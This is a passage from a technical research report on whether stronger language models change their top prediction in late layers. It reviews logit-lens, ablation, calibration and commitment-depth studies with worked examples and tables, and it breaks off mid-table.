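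In the paper's one result about size itself, Deng found that the last point at which $D_\ell$ had the opposite sign from its final value moved later as Qwen2.5 models grew. In the 32B models, this point was on average 55 to 59 percent of the way through the network, and the paper classed 13 to 19 percent of items as late-binding, the highest share in the family. This supports the hypothesis for size, but the average is well before a reference layer at 75 percent, so most of these changes would not be late flips. The measure also relies on the logit lens, which was badly wrong for Llama, and its errors could vary with model size.

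### Removing the last layers

To test whether late layers correct these wrong preferences, Deng multiplied the writes of the last 15 percent of layers by 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Removing these writes entirely lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 278 pairs only from 98 to 95 percent. Most of the answers that changed were on pairs with large dips. In the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11 percent of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.7 percent and none.

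With a multiplier of 0, the model decodes the stream from about 85 percent of the depth, just as the logit lens would. This version of the test therefore counts late flips between two candidates, with the layer at 85 percent as the reference. On these prompts, the last layers add a modest net 3 points to accuracy.

The equivalence also makes the result weaker causal evidence. At a multiplier of 0, the test compares logit-lens readings from the middle layers with another logit-lens reading at 85 percent, so it is not an independent check on the lens. Multipliers of 0.5 and 0.25 provide a more independent check because the late layers still run on altered input.

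Compression is a more independent test because it damages the weights instead of removing whole layers. When Deng replaced the late MLPs' weight matrices with simpler approximations in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 3B, items with large dips were three to seven times as likely to change answer. Rounding all the weights to fewer bits also changed answers, but the dip did not predict which ones. These results fit the idea that certain answers depend on correction in the late layers. However, deleting the less important half of the channels in middle-layer MLPs also mostly affected items with large dips, so some of these items may just be sensitive to damage anywhere in the network.

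Deng's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its results come from one training run or one set of prompts. The core evidence covers two narrow kinds of prompt with one-token answers. When the models wrote free answers, damage to the late layers tended to break either nearly all the answers or too few to analyse. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary text shows the same pattern.

### The early-exit score across generations

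Early-exit decoding saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer. It works only if that layer's output is already close to the final one, so a model that often changes its answer late should be badly suited to it. Wei and colleagues developed a score for how well a model suits early exit. For a model with $L$ layers that stops after layer $\ell$, let $w_\ell = (L-\ell)/L$ be the share of layers it skips. Let $S_\ell$ be the cosine similarity between the logits at that layer and the final logits, and let $\tilde S_\ell$ be the same number on a scale from 0 to 1. The two combine as

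$$A_\ell = \tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\, w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of similarity against speed. The model's score is the average of $A_\ell$ over all layers but the last. The prompts were 100 from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Year | Early-exit score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2023 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 0.36 |
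| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 0.41 |
| Gemma3 | 2025 | 0.42 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2025 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that the score declines across generations. In the Llama family, the score drops once, between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and then stays about level. In the Qwen family, it rises with every generation, and Qwen3-8B nearly matches Llama2-7B. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scores higher than both of those models. It even scores higher than two models trained specifically for early exit, which score 0.54 and 0.56.

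The full list has 14 other general-purpose models, excluding those trained for early exit and those built on Mamba, a non-transformer architecture. The six from 2024 average 0.43 and the seven from 2025 average 0.47. The remaining model, Llama2-7B, is the only one from 2023, so the decline depends almost entirely on it.

A second experiment supports the decline somewhat better. Wei and colleagues let each model stop at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final ones, with the threshold set so that accuracy fell by at most about 5 points. On MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7 percent of its layers on average, Llama3-8B 0.18 percent and Qwen3-8B 0.10 percent. GPT-OSS-20B, the newest of these models, is again the exception, at 7.3 percent. The experiment also shows a weakness of the score. Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B have nearly the same score, but Llama2-7B could skip nearly fifty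 times as large a share of its layers.

### Why similarity is not a flip count

Two lists of logits can be very similar and still have different top tokens. Suppose the final logits are 5 for "Olympia", 4 for "Seattle" and 0 for "the". An earlier layer with logits of 4, 5 and 0 ranks "Seattle" first, yet its cosine similarity with the final logits is 0.98. A layer with 1, −4 and 0 already ranks "Olympia" first, but its similarity is −0.42. A flip count would record a change only for the first layer, although the second is much less similar to the final logits.

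This mismatch also appears in real models. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has the highest score, logit similarity is high throughout the network, while the overlap between each layer's top ten tokens and the final top ten goes up and down. In Qwen2-7B, which has one of the lowest scores, similarity is low or negative in most layers, even as this overlap grows in the later ones. The overlap, like flips, depends on which tokens rank highest, though neither measure counts flips.

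The score also gives little weight to late layers, because stopping there saves little computation. If $\alpha$ is one half and similarity is equal at every layer, the last quarter of the network accounts for only about an eighth of the score. The score would therefore change little if most late flips disappeared or if their number doubled.

The rescaling makes differences between models look smaller than they are. If $\tilde S_\ell$ is $(1+S_\ell)/2$ and $\alpha$ is again one half, a 32-layer model whose intermediate logits had zero similarity to the final ones would score 0.47, and one whose every layer matched the output perfectly would score 0.67. Qwen2-7B's score of 0.36 fits this calculation, because its similarity is often negative, which can bring the score below 0.47.

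### Larger and further-trained models

Wei and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families and found that larger ones usually have higher early-exit scores. They attribute this to redundancy, since larger models have more layers and parameters they can do without. If a high score meant few late flips, larger models would flip less, but Deng found that larger Qwen2.5 models settle later, which suggests the reverse. Both results can be true, because most of a larger model's logits may approach their final values early while the order of two close candidates changes late.

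In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effect of size also depends on the difficulty of the question. They gave models short stories about family relations that ended in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and varied the number of relations the model had to combine from 2 to 10. In most smaller models, accuracy under the logit lens began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories. Easy questions could therefore make accuracy appear to rise earlier in larger models than in smaller ones, a difference that hard questions could hide.

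The results for further training are more consistent, though they too are based mostly on similarity or the logit lens. Wei and colleagues followed Pythia-12B through its pretraining, an unusually clean comparison because only the amount of training changes. Early in training, similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose steeply near the output. They also found that Qwen3-4B's logits came to resemble its final logits at later layers in the instruct version than in the base version.

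In *The Alignment Paradox*, post-training clearly delayed commitment in one of two model families and hardly changed it in the other. The paper gives commitment depths only for answers with a final probability of about 95 percent or more. For correct answers in the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the average commitment depth was layer 27.2 in the base model and 27.3 in the instruct model. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, post-training moved the average from layer 31.6 to layer 35.4. Late commitment sets only an upper limit on late flips, but post-training raised that limit considerably in Qwen3-8B.

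This seems to conflict with the table of dips above, where post-training had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B. But one study used factual questions and the other used reversed statements. The readouts also differed, since the commitment depths come from the logit lens and the dips come from transplanted states. Post-training may have moved the middle layers' coordinates further from those of the output, which would delay commitment under the logit lens without changing the answer the model was forming. Applying both methods to the same prompts would help decide between these explanations.

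Size and post-training may also reinforce each other. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens on models that had gone through DeepSeek's R1 training for step-by-step reasoning. This training made the probability of the final answer rise later in the network at 32B, but had much less effect at 7B. Deng's Qwen2.5 results show a similar interaction, with little effect below 3B and the largest effect at 32B. The two findings are not fully independent, because the R1 models of these sizes are built on Qwen2.5. Still, they suggest that comparing a small base model with a large instruct model would mix two effects that cannot simply be added.

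### Other differences between the models

Larger models do not always have more layers. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so a reference layer at 75 percent of depth leaves nine layers after it in the smaller model and seven in the larger. Setting the reference as a fraction of depth is still the best available choice. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) measured how spread out the predictions were at each layer and found that, plotted against relative depth, the curves matched closely across sizes within a family and differed more between families. This supports comparing sizes within a family, although two models can have the same spread at every layer and still differ in which token is most probable.

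Vocabularies can differ too. If one model has a single token for "Olympia" and another splits it in two, the correct first token differs between them. Models from the same generation of one family usually share a vocabulary, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not.

A model's accuracy can affect its flip count. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models and found that wrong answers tended to settle later than right ones. The correlations were weak, mostly below 0.3, but 97 percent were positive. In *What do your logits know?*, making inputs harder, by adding noise to the images or asking about less prominent objects, increased the number of changes between layers. More of the items are hard for a weaker model, so it may change its answer more often on the same questions for that reason alone. This would offset any tendency for stronger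 models to flip more. One remedy is to count flips only on items that every model answers correctly, although these will tend to be the easy ones.

Training the lens adds its own noise, and it takes a lot of compute for large models. According to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026), earlier work had applied trained lenses only to models of up to 20 billion parameters. The paper's lens design needs less compute, which made it possible to train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In tests on the smallest GPT-2, one version of the design had as many parameters as the ordinary tuned lens and matched the model's output equally well, but the two lenses agreed on the top token only 79 percent of the time, averaged over layers. The recommended version, which needs less compute, agreed with the tuned lens 70 percent of the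 time. Agreement was higher near the output, but a difference of a few points between two models' flip rates could still come from their lenses.

Prompt format can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. On factual questions, *The Alignment Paradox* counted 864 confident errors from the instruct version of Mistral-7B with plain prompts and 1,630 with the chat format. The format can also cause late flips. Curth and colleagues gave all their models plain text, including Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model with extensive post-training. On the hardest stories, its accuracy under the logit lens reached 50 percent in the intermediate layers and fell to 10 percent at the output, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. They attribute this partly to the missing chat format. A count of late flips would include these cases as correct answers that a strong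 model overturned, although a different prompt might remove many of them.

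## Testing whether confidence explains the flips

A model's confidence can rise in at least three ways. All its logits can grow in proportion, its leading token can be further ahead at the reference layer, or its late layers can push harder towards a different token, which then wins. Each raises the probability of the final answer, but they have different effects on the number of late flips. Stronger models' higher confidence at the output therefore doesn't show whether they should flip more or less.

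### Three ways to raise confidence

In an imaginary model, "Seattle" leads "Olympia" by 1.0 at the reference layer on two prompts. On prompt 1, the late layers shift the margin by 1.5 towards "Olympia", which wins by 0.5. On prompt 2, they shift it by 0.5 in the same direction, so "Seattle" still wins by 0.5. If we count only these two tokens, the winner has a probability of 62 percent on both prompts. Each row of the table below changes the model in one way. Positive margins favour "Seattle", and the normalization divisor stays the same for simplicity.

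| Change to the model | Prompt 1, reference → final | Prompt 2, reference → final | Average final confidence | Late flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 → −0.5 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 62% | 1 |
| All logits doubled | 2.0 → −1.0 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 73% | 1 |
| Reference margins raised by 1.0 | 2.0 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.5 | 72% | 0 |
| Late shifts towards "Olympia" tripled | 1.0 → −3.5 | 1.0 → −0.5 | 80% | 2 |

All three changes increase confidence, but the number of flips stays the same, falls or rises depending on the change. Doubling every logit (uniform sharpening) keeps the tokens in the same order at every layer, so the same prompts flip.

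Uniform sharpening can still change a count that uses a probability threshold. Suppose a researcher counts a flip only if the early leader had a probability of at least 80 percent. A margin of 1.0 gives "Seattle" a probability of 73 percent, so the flip on prompt 1 doesn't count. Doubling the margin to 2.0 raises that to 88 percent, so the flip counts, even though both models rank the tokens identically throughout.

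A model can also have small margins at the reference layer and become confident only later. If both reference margins were 0.2, the original late shifts would flip both prompts, and final confidence would average 68 percent. The extra flips would then occur because the model was not yet confident at the reference layer. For a given reference margin, only stronger late writes in favour of a rival add flips.

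### When confidence changes and accuracy doesn't

Late layers can change a model's confidence a lot while accuracy hardly moves. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) gave MMLU questions to Phi-2, Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, shuffled the four answer options and applied the logit lens after every layer. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If 100 answers each have a probability of 90 percent and 70 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over groups of answers with similar probabilities, weighted by group size.

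Phi-2 has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. Its accuracy was close to random guessing until layer 22, rose until layer 26 and then barely changed. Calibration error rose after layer 25, peaked around layer 28 and fell towards the end. The model became overconfident and then partly corrected this, in what Joshi and colleagues call a "confidence correction phase". They found similar trends in the other three models.

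Answers can flip even when accuracy stays steady, so this may not be a change in confidence alone. If 10 of 100 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 others from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same while 20 answers flipped. Answers can also move between two wrong options without affecting accuracy. The change in accuracy after the reference layer therefore gives only a lower limit on late flips, and counting them would require the top option on each question.

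Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in Phi-2's residual stream that controls confidence. They scaled the change in the stream at each of the last three layers to length 1 and averaged the results. Adding a small multiple of this vector to the stream lowered the calibration error without harming accuracy. A vector computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

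Because the vector is an average of late writes, adding it roughly strengthens them. The steady accuracy suggests that part of what late layers write changes confidence without favouring a rival answer. But the same vector is used for every question, so it leaves out anything the late layers write for a particular question, which is the part most likely to change "Seattle" to "Olympia". The vector also failed to generalize to Mistral and Llama-2.

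The correction phase was clearest on knowledge questions, such as those in MMLU. On reasoning datasets, accuracy kept rising gradually with depth, so it was hard to separate changes in confidence from changes in the answers. Reasoning questions are therefore less suitable than knowledge questions for studying confidence on its own, though they may be better for finding late flips.

### Suppression in the final layers

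Lad, Lee and colleagues divided a model's computation into four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They called the last stage "residual sharpening", then renamed it "residual calibration" in the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025). They studied 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a million tokens of ordinary text.

Their account of the final stage depends on two kinds of MLP neuron, prediction neurons that raise the logits of specific tokens and suppression neurons that lower them. Prediction neurons are most common about 85 percent of the way through the model. Closer to the output, suppression neurons outnumber them and the vectors the MLPs output become longer. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread across tokens, generally falls.

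Suppressing a token can sharpen a prediction or flip it. Suppose "Seattle", "Olympia" and "Tacoma" have logits of 3, 2.5 and 2, which gives an entropy of 1.02. Lowering "Tacoma" by 3 keeps "Seattle" in front with a higher probability, and entropy falls to 0.72. Lowering "Seattle" by 3 instead puts "Olympia" in front, and entropy falls to 0.83. Entropy can therefore fall with no flips or with many.

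The deletion experiments give better evidence about how tokens are ranked. Lad and colleagues removed one layer at a time and found that removing early or final layers did the most damage. When only the last layer is removed, the share of top tokens that change is a late flip rate, as in Deng's test, here measured against the second-to-last layer. The damage from removing the last layer suggests that it does more than adjust confidence, although it may partly be converting the residual stream into the output's coordinates.

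They also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network lowered the final entropy, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth improved benchmark scores. They suggest that sharpening was probably why the scores improved. But uniform sharpening never changes the top token, so it can't improve accuracy on one-token answers. Either the repeated layers changed how some tokens ranked, or the benchmarks compared the total probabilities of multi-token answers, in which case sharpening can change which answer has the highest total.

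In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 25 percent of the neurons per layer were suppression neurons and nearly 15 percent were prediction neurons, at least five times the densities in GPT-2 and three times those in Pythia. If the additional suppression neurons tended to lower the leading token, they could produce more late flips. But Lad and colleagues classified neurons by their output weights, which don't show how often a neuron is active or whether it lowers that token on a given prompt. The model families also differ in their training data, so capability may not explain the difference.

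### Answers that end with high confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* directly compares confidence across layers in base and instruct models. It uses 22,267 factual questions and counts an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 95 percent. Five base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, while their instruct versions each gave between 560 and 2,061.

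The layer-by-layer analysis covers only confident answers from the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. It uses 500 correct answers from each of the four models. It also uses 500 errors from each instruct model, all of which had to recur when the model answered the same question several times. The base models made so few confident errors that the analysis includes all of them, 97 from Mistral-7B and 50 from Qwen3-8B.

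This selection partly determines the result. If a token has a probability of 95 percent, the others share the remaining 5 percent, so its margin over the runner-up is at least $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. The threshold applies to the whole answer, so the first token can fall slightly below it. But nearly all the selected answers must end with a large margin, whichever model produced them.

In Mistral-7B, the margin between the top two tokens stayed at or below about 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, and the entropy stayed above 2 nats, roughly the entropy of seven equally likely tokens. The margin then passed 4 within three layers. In roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, the top token matched the final one less than 25 percent of the time. If that figure applies to each layer separately, the late flip rate at layer 24 was above 75 percent in both the base and instruct models.

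Those flips would mostly replace a token that was barely ahead, as in the example with reference margins of 0.2, rather than an answer in which the model had been confident. The logit lens may also be decoding these layers badly, which would lower both the margins and the match rate.

On average, the models committed to their confident errors in the last 15 percent of the network, as they did with the correct answers described earlier. In Mistral-7B, the average commitment depth moved only from layer 27.9 in the base model to 28.4 in the instruct model, even though post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 14. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, it moved from layer 32.1 to 35.3. Confident errors can therefore increase greatly whether or not commitment moves much later. Because the errors were selected to have roughly the same final confidence, this comparison can't show whether more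 confident answers flip more often.

The paper is inconsistent about the margins. Its main text describes the same late rise in base and instruct models, but an appendix describes the base models' margins as modest. The appendix also reports entropy at layer 16 as 2.7 standard deviations lower in the instruct models. If this reflects a larger lead for the top-ranked token, post-training should reduce late flips unless the late layers also write more strongly against that token.

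Measurements after each stage of post-training cover all the questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The last stage in the Llama series uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The table gives the average entropy and margin at the first token of the answer.

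| Model and stage | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 3.15 | 1.59 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.70 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 2.02 |

In the Llama series, entropy fell and the margin rose at every stage, as they would under uniform sharpening. In Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the entropy by 37 percent but slightly lowered the margin. Uniform sharpening can't do this, because it increases every margin. However, the fine-tuned model gave answers about 10 tokens long, compared with about 3 for the base model, so its first token was probably often a word such as "The".

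A longer DPO run on Mistral-7B gives clearer evidence that training did more than sharpen the model's predictions. Between the first and tenth passes through the data, the average margin rose from 3.6 to 4.5 and accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 percent. The model always output its most probable token, so uniform sharpening would have left every answer unchanged. Training must therefore have changed which token ranked first on some questions. However, this comparison is between versions of a model, so it doesn't show whether the late layers caused the changes.

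The rise in confidence near the output also seems to conflict with the correction phase in Phi-2, where Joshi and colleagues saw overconfidence shrink in the final layers. Lad and colleagues also tested Phi-2 and reported that entropy generally fell in those layers, which means confidence rose. The prompts may explain the difference, since Lad and colleagues used ordinary text and Joshi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. *The Alignment Paradox* selected answers that ended with high confidence, so it was unlikely to find a late fall in confidence.

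### Uncertain answers

Evidence from single models suggests that they flip more when they are less confident. In *What do your logits know?*, predictions switched between "yes" and "no" across layers more often for harder images, and less prominent objects also lowered confidence at the output. If confidence caused flips, one might expect the opposite pattern, with more flips on the questions where a model is most confident.

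A default answer of "yes" in the middle layers may explain part of this effect. Under heavy noise, these layers often still favoured "yes" while the final layers moved towards "no". If the middle layers favour "yes" for almost any image, noise will add a flip whenever it changes the final answer to "no", even if the model is no less certain. The lens may contribute to this default, because the researchers trained it on ordinary text but applied it to questions about images. They also counted flips across every layer, and the predictions fluctuated most in the early and middle layers.

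*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used wrong answers as its uncertain cases and found a much weaker relationship. The probability of the final answer jumped at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but then stayed lower for wrong answers.

This fits the weak correlations between wrongness and commitment depth mentioned earlier. According to the paper's text, 80 percent of them are below 0.3, but in its table the count is 58 out of 85, or 68 percent. Even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9 percent of the variation in commitment depth.

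The results of these two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one counts prediction changes and the other measures commitment depth. Suppose that on a noisy image, a model changes from "yes" to "no" five times before settling on "no" at layer 20. On a clearer image, it might change only once, from "yes" to "no" at layer 20. The noisy image produces many more changes, but the commitment depth is the same.

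Wrong answers are also an imperfect sign of uncertainty, because models can be confidently wrong, as *The Alignment Paradox* shows. Even among confident answers, the instruct version of Mistral-7B settled on wrong answers about one layer later than right ones, so low final confidence probably doesn't fully explain the delay. The instruct version of Qwen3-8B settled on right and wrong answers at the same depth.

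The study of uncertainty also tested whether competence matters. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the more accurate the model was on a dataset, the later its wrong answers settled relative to its right ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed a similar trend that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two larger models showed no significant trend. These results provide little support for the idea that stronger models behave differently, because they compare tasks for the same model, and especially because the trend was missing in the larger models.

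A relationship that holds within each model can also reverse when models are compared. Suppose a weaker model flips on 10 percent of its confident answers and 20 percent of its uncertain ones, while a stronger model flips on 30 and 40 percent. If half of the weaker model's answers and 90 percent of the stronger model's are confident, the weaker model flips on 15 percent overall and the stronger on 31 percent. The more confident model flips more even though each model flips less on its confident answers, so something other than confidence must be responsible for the higher rate.

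### Matching margins and rescaling writes

A researcher can test uniform sharpening by multiplying the logits at every layer by the same positive constant and counting the late flips again. The count should not change, because this scaling preserves the ranking of predictions. If it does change, the likely causes are rounding, ties or an error in the code. Uniform sharpening therefore cannot explain ordinary late flips. If the count uses a probability threshold, the researcher can rescale each model's logits so that average confidence at the reference layer is equal across models. Any remaining difference between models is not due to their average sharpness.

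Stronger models may flip more predictions only because they have more near-ties at the reference layer. If so, stronger and weaker models should flip at the same rate on prompts with similar margins at that layer. Any remaining difference would refute this explanation and suggest that what the later layers write differs between the models. The opposite claim, that a larger early lead itself causes flips, implies that the flip rate should rise with the margin. A flat or falling rate would refute that claim.

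Comparing models at the same raw margin can show a difference in flip rates that comes only from the scale of their logits. Suppose two models are identical except that one has doubled logits, and the original flips on 40 percent of prompts with a margin of 0.5 and 20 percent of those with a margin of 1.0. The doubled model has a margin of 1.0 on the prompts where the original had 0.5. At a margin of 1.0, the doubled model therefore flips on 40 percent of prompts and the original on 20 percent, even though both give the same answer to every prompt at every layer. Dividing each model's margins by their standard deviation across the same prompts removes the difference in scale.

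To test the explanation based on late writes, a researcher can record the late writes, multiply their sum by a number $s$ and add the result to the stream at the reference layer. With RMS normalization, and in the notation of the flip condition, the rival overtakes the leader when $s$ exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{x \cdot u}{-\Delta \cdot u},$$

provided the late writes favour the rival. In the four-component example from the start of the report, $x \cdot u$ was 4 and the late writes lowered it by 5, so $s^*$ is 0.8. The flip would survive a 10 percent cut in the late writes but not a 30 percent cut. For the two prompts in the table above, $s^*$ is 0.67 and 2. Doubling all the logits leaves these values unchanged, so they are easier to compare across models than raw margins.

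For any two given tokens, reducing $s$ can remove flips but not add them, so a lower flip rate after the reduction is not evidence that stronger writes explain the stronger model's extra flips. To test that explanation, the researcher can take prompts with matched reference margins, adjust for each model's logit scale, and reduce the stronger model's late writes until their average shift towards the rival equals the weaker model's. If the explanation is right, the two models should then flip at about the same rate. It fails if the stronger model still flips more, or if its shifts towards the rival were no larger than the weaker model's before the reduction.

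Scaling recorded writes tests only the arithmetic, because later layers would normally respond to the altered stream. The researcher should therefore also scale each late layer's write while the model runs and let the following layers recompute theirs. Small changes, such as multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1, are less likely than large ones to produce states the model never encounters in normal use.

Rescaling both the late writes and the final logits can separate flips from confidence. Strengthening a weaker model's late writes may add flips and raise its final confidence. Dividing the final logits by a constant can then restore the original average confidence without undoing any of the new flips.

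## Testing whether earlier settling explains the flips

If "settled" means that the model has reached its commitment depth, the earlier-settling explanation is self-contradictory. The final token leads from that layer on by definition, so no later layer can overturn it. A model that commits on more prompts before the reference layer therefore has fewer left on which it can flip late. For the explanation to work, a later layer must be able to overturn a settled answer. That requires a definition of "settled" that uses earlier layers alone, such as the rule of eight layers in a row.

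Even under that definition, settling earlier does not by itself produce more late flips, because the extra layers in which an answer can be replaced come before the reference layer. Suppose each layer of a 32-layer model has a 1 percent chance of replacing a settled answer. An answer that settles at layer 10 then has a 20 percent chance of being replaced at a later layer, and one that settles at layer 20 has an 11 percent chance. But if both answers still lead at the reference layer, layer 24, only eight layers remain, and the chance of a late flip is 8 percent for both.

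### More overturns and fewer flips

Earlier settling can even reduce the number of flips while increasing the number of overturns. In the invented example below, two models answer the same 100 questions. In both, the late layers overturn 10 percent of settled answers and replace 70 percent of leading tokens that haven't settled. The models differ only in how many answers have settled by the reference layer.

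| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Settled answers | 40 | 80 |
| Overturned | 4 | 8 |
| Unsettled answers | 60 | 20 |
| Replaced | 42 | 14 |
| All late flips | 46 | 22 |

Overturns double in the stronger model, but total late flips fall by more than half. The stronger model would therefore seem to change its answers more often if a researcher counted only overturns, but less often if they counted all late flips.

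Let $s$ be the share of answers that have settled, $p$ the chance that a settled answer flips and $q$ the chance that an unsettled one does. The late flip rate is

$$F = sp + (1-s)q = q - s(q-p),$$

and the overturn rate is $sp$. Raising $s$ alone always adds overturns, but it adds flips only if $p$ is greater than $q$, which would mean that settled answers are less stable than unsettled ones. This is possible when the settled answer is a default. In the sentiment task described earlier, "positive" can lead for many layers and then lose on every negative review. Otherwise, one would expect a token that has only just taken the lead to be easier to displace.

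To match the weaker model's 46 flips, the stronger model's late layers would have to overturn 40 percent of its settled answers instead of 10 percent. More flips among its 20 unsettled answers would not be enough, because even if all of them flipped, the total would be only 28. So if stronger models do settle more often and also flip more, the cause must be that their late layers overturn a larger share of settled answers.

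### The layer where models choose an option

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, studied when models choose an answer to multiple-choice questions. They tested instruct versions of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the four option letters against each other. The "hard decision layer" is the one at which the option that eventually wins makes its largest average gain in rank. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, but the text and results use the largest gain.)

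This definition starts from the final answer, so it is closer to measuring average commitment depth than settling. If a wrong option ranked first from layer 10 to layer 24 and was then overtaken, the measure would show only that the final answer had ranked lower until then.

However, we can estimate from the published ranks how often the leading option changes after the decision layer. On QASC, whose questions require combining several facts, the eventual winner in Qwen3-4B had an average rank of 1.04 at the decision layer, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Those numbers fit an option that already led on 96 of every 100 questions and ranked second on the other four. For the other models, the same calculation gives a range, because the eventual winner could have ranked second, third or fourth when it did not lead. The last column below shows these estimates for QASC.

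| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy | Leader at the layer is not the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 28% | 59% | 74% | 35–37% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 38% | 56% | 62% | 17–22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 31% | 70% | 72% | 4% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 27% | 51% | 67% | 30–38% |

The jump in accuracy fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that models collect the valid options early and choose among them later. But the choice is nearly final only in Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B chose earliest and later changed its leading option on more than a third of the questions. That result alone would support earlier settling as the explanation for the flips, but Granite chose latest and changed its leading option about as often. Many of Llama's changes may also come before a reference layer at 75 percent of the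 network's depth, whereas all of Granite's come in the last fifth.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that models with more parameters settle earlier, since the decision layer falls at 56 percent of the depth in the 8B model and at 80 percent in the 2B model. With four models, a perfect ordering in this direction would arise by chance one time in 24. The models also come from four families, and those with more parameters have no more layers than the smaller ones. Deng found the opposite within one family, Qwen2.5, where larger models settle later.

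The trend also weakens if "stronger" means more accurate. Qwen3-4B had the highest final accuracy on three of the four datasets, yet its predictions settled later than those of Llama and Mistral.

The fine-tuning results are more useful because they compare a model with the same model after more training. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Llama and Qwen separately on each dataset, using 8,000 to 10,000 examples. The decision layer did not change in seven of eight cases. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama's final accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent, while its accuracy at layer 18 fell from 63 to 60 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its final accuracy rose from 59 to 65 percent, while its accuracy at layer 18 fell from 45 to 40 percent. Fine-tuning seems to have added corrections after layer 18 without making Llama choose earlier. In Qwen, most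 of the improvement was already present at the decision layer. Each test had 100 questions, so a change of five points is five questions, and the contrast between Llama and Qwen needs a larger sample.

The labels on the options can affect late flips more than training does. With the letters A to D, Qwen's accuracy on QASC rose from 70 to 72 percent after layer 25. With roman numerals on the same questions, it rose from 57 to 77 percent. Final accuracy was similar in both cases, but the late layers made a much larger correction with roman numerals. A difference in late flips between models could therefore come from how familiar each model is with the answer format.

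### Right answers that lose in the late layers

In Llama's results on QASC, about 36 questions had a new leading option after layer 18, but accuracy rose by only 15 points. At least 15 of those changes must have been from wrong to right. The other 21 or so could include changes between two wrong options, as well as changes from right to wrong offset by an equal number of extra corrections. In the usual version of the settling explanation, a plausible early answer gives way to a better one, but several studies have looked for the reverse.

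Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the term "overthinking" to language models, borrowing it from work by Kaya and colleagues on stopping neural networks early. They asked models to classify short texts after a series of worked examples. In one condition, the examples had the correct labels. In the other, the labels were swapped so that every example of a given class had the same wrong label. The researchers decoded each layer with the logit lens.

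Accuracy was similar in the two conditions through the early layers and then diverged. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones because the model increasingly gave the swapped label. Halawi and colleagues then set the writes of the late layers to zero, using the same cut-off for all 14 datasets within each model. The table shows average accuracy, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

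| Model | False examples, full model | Late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5B | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
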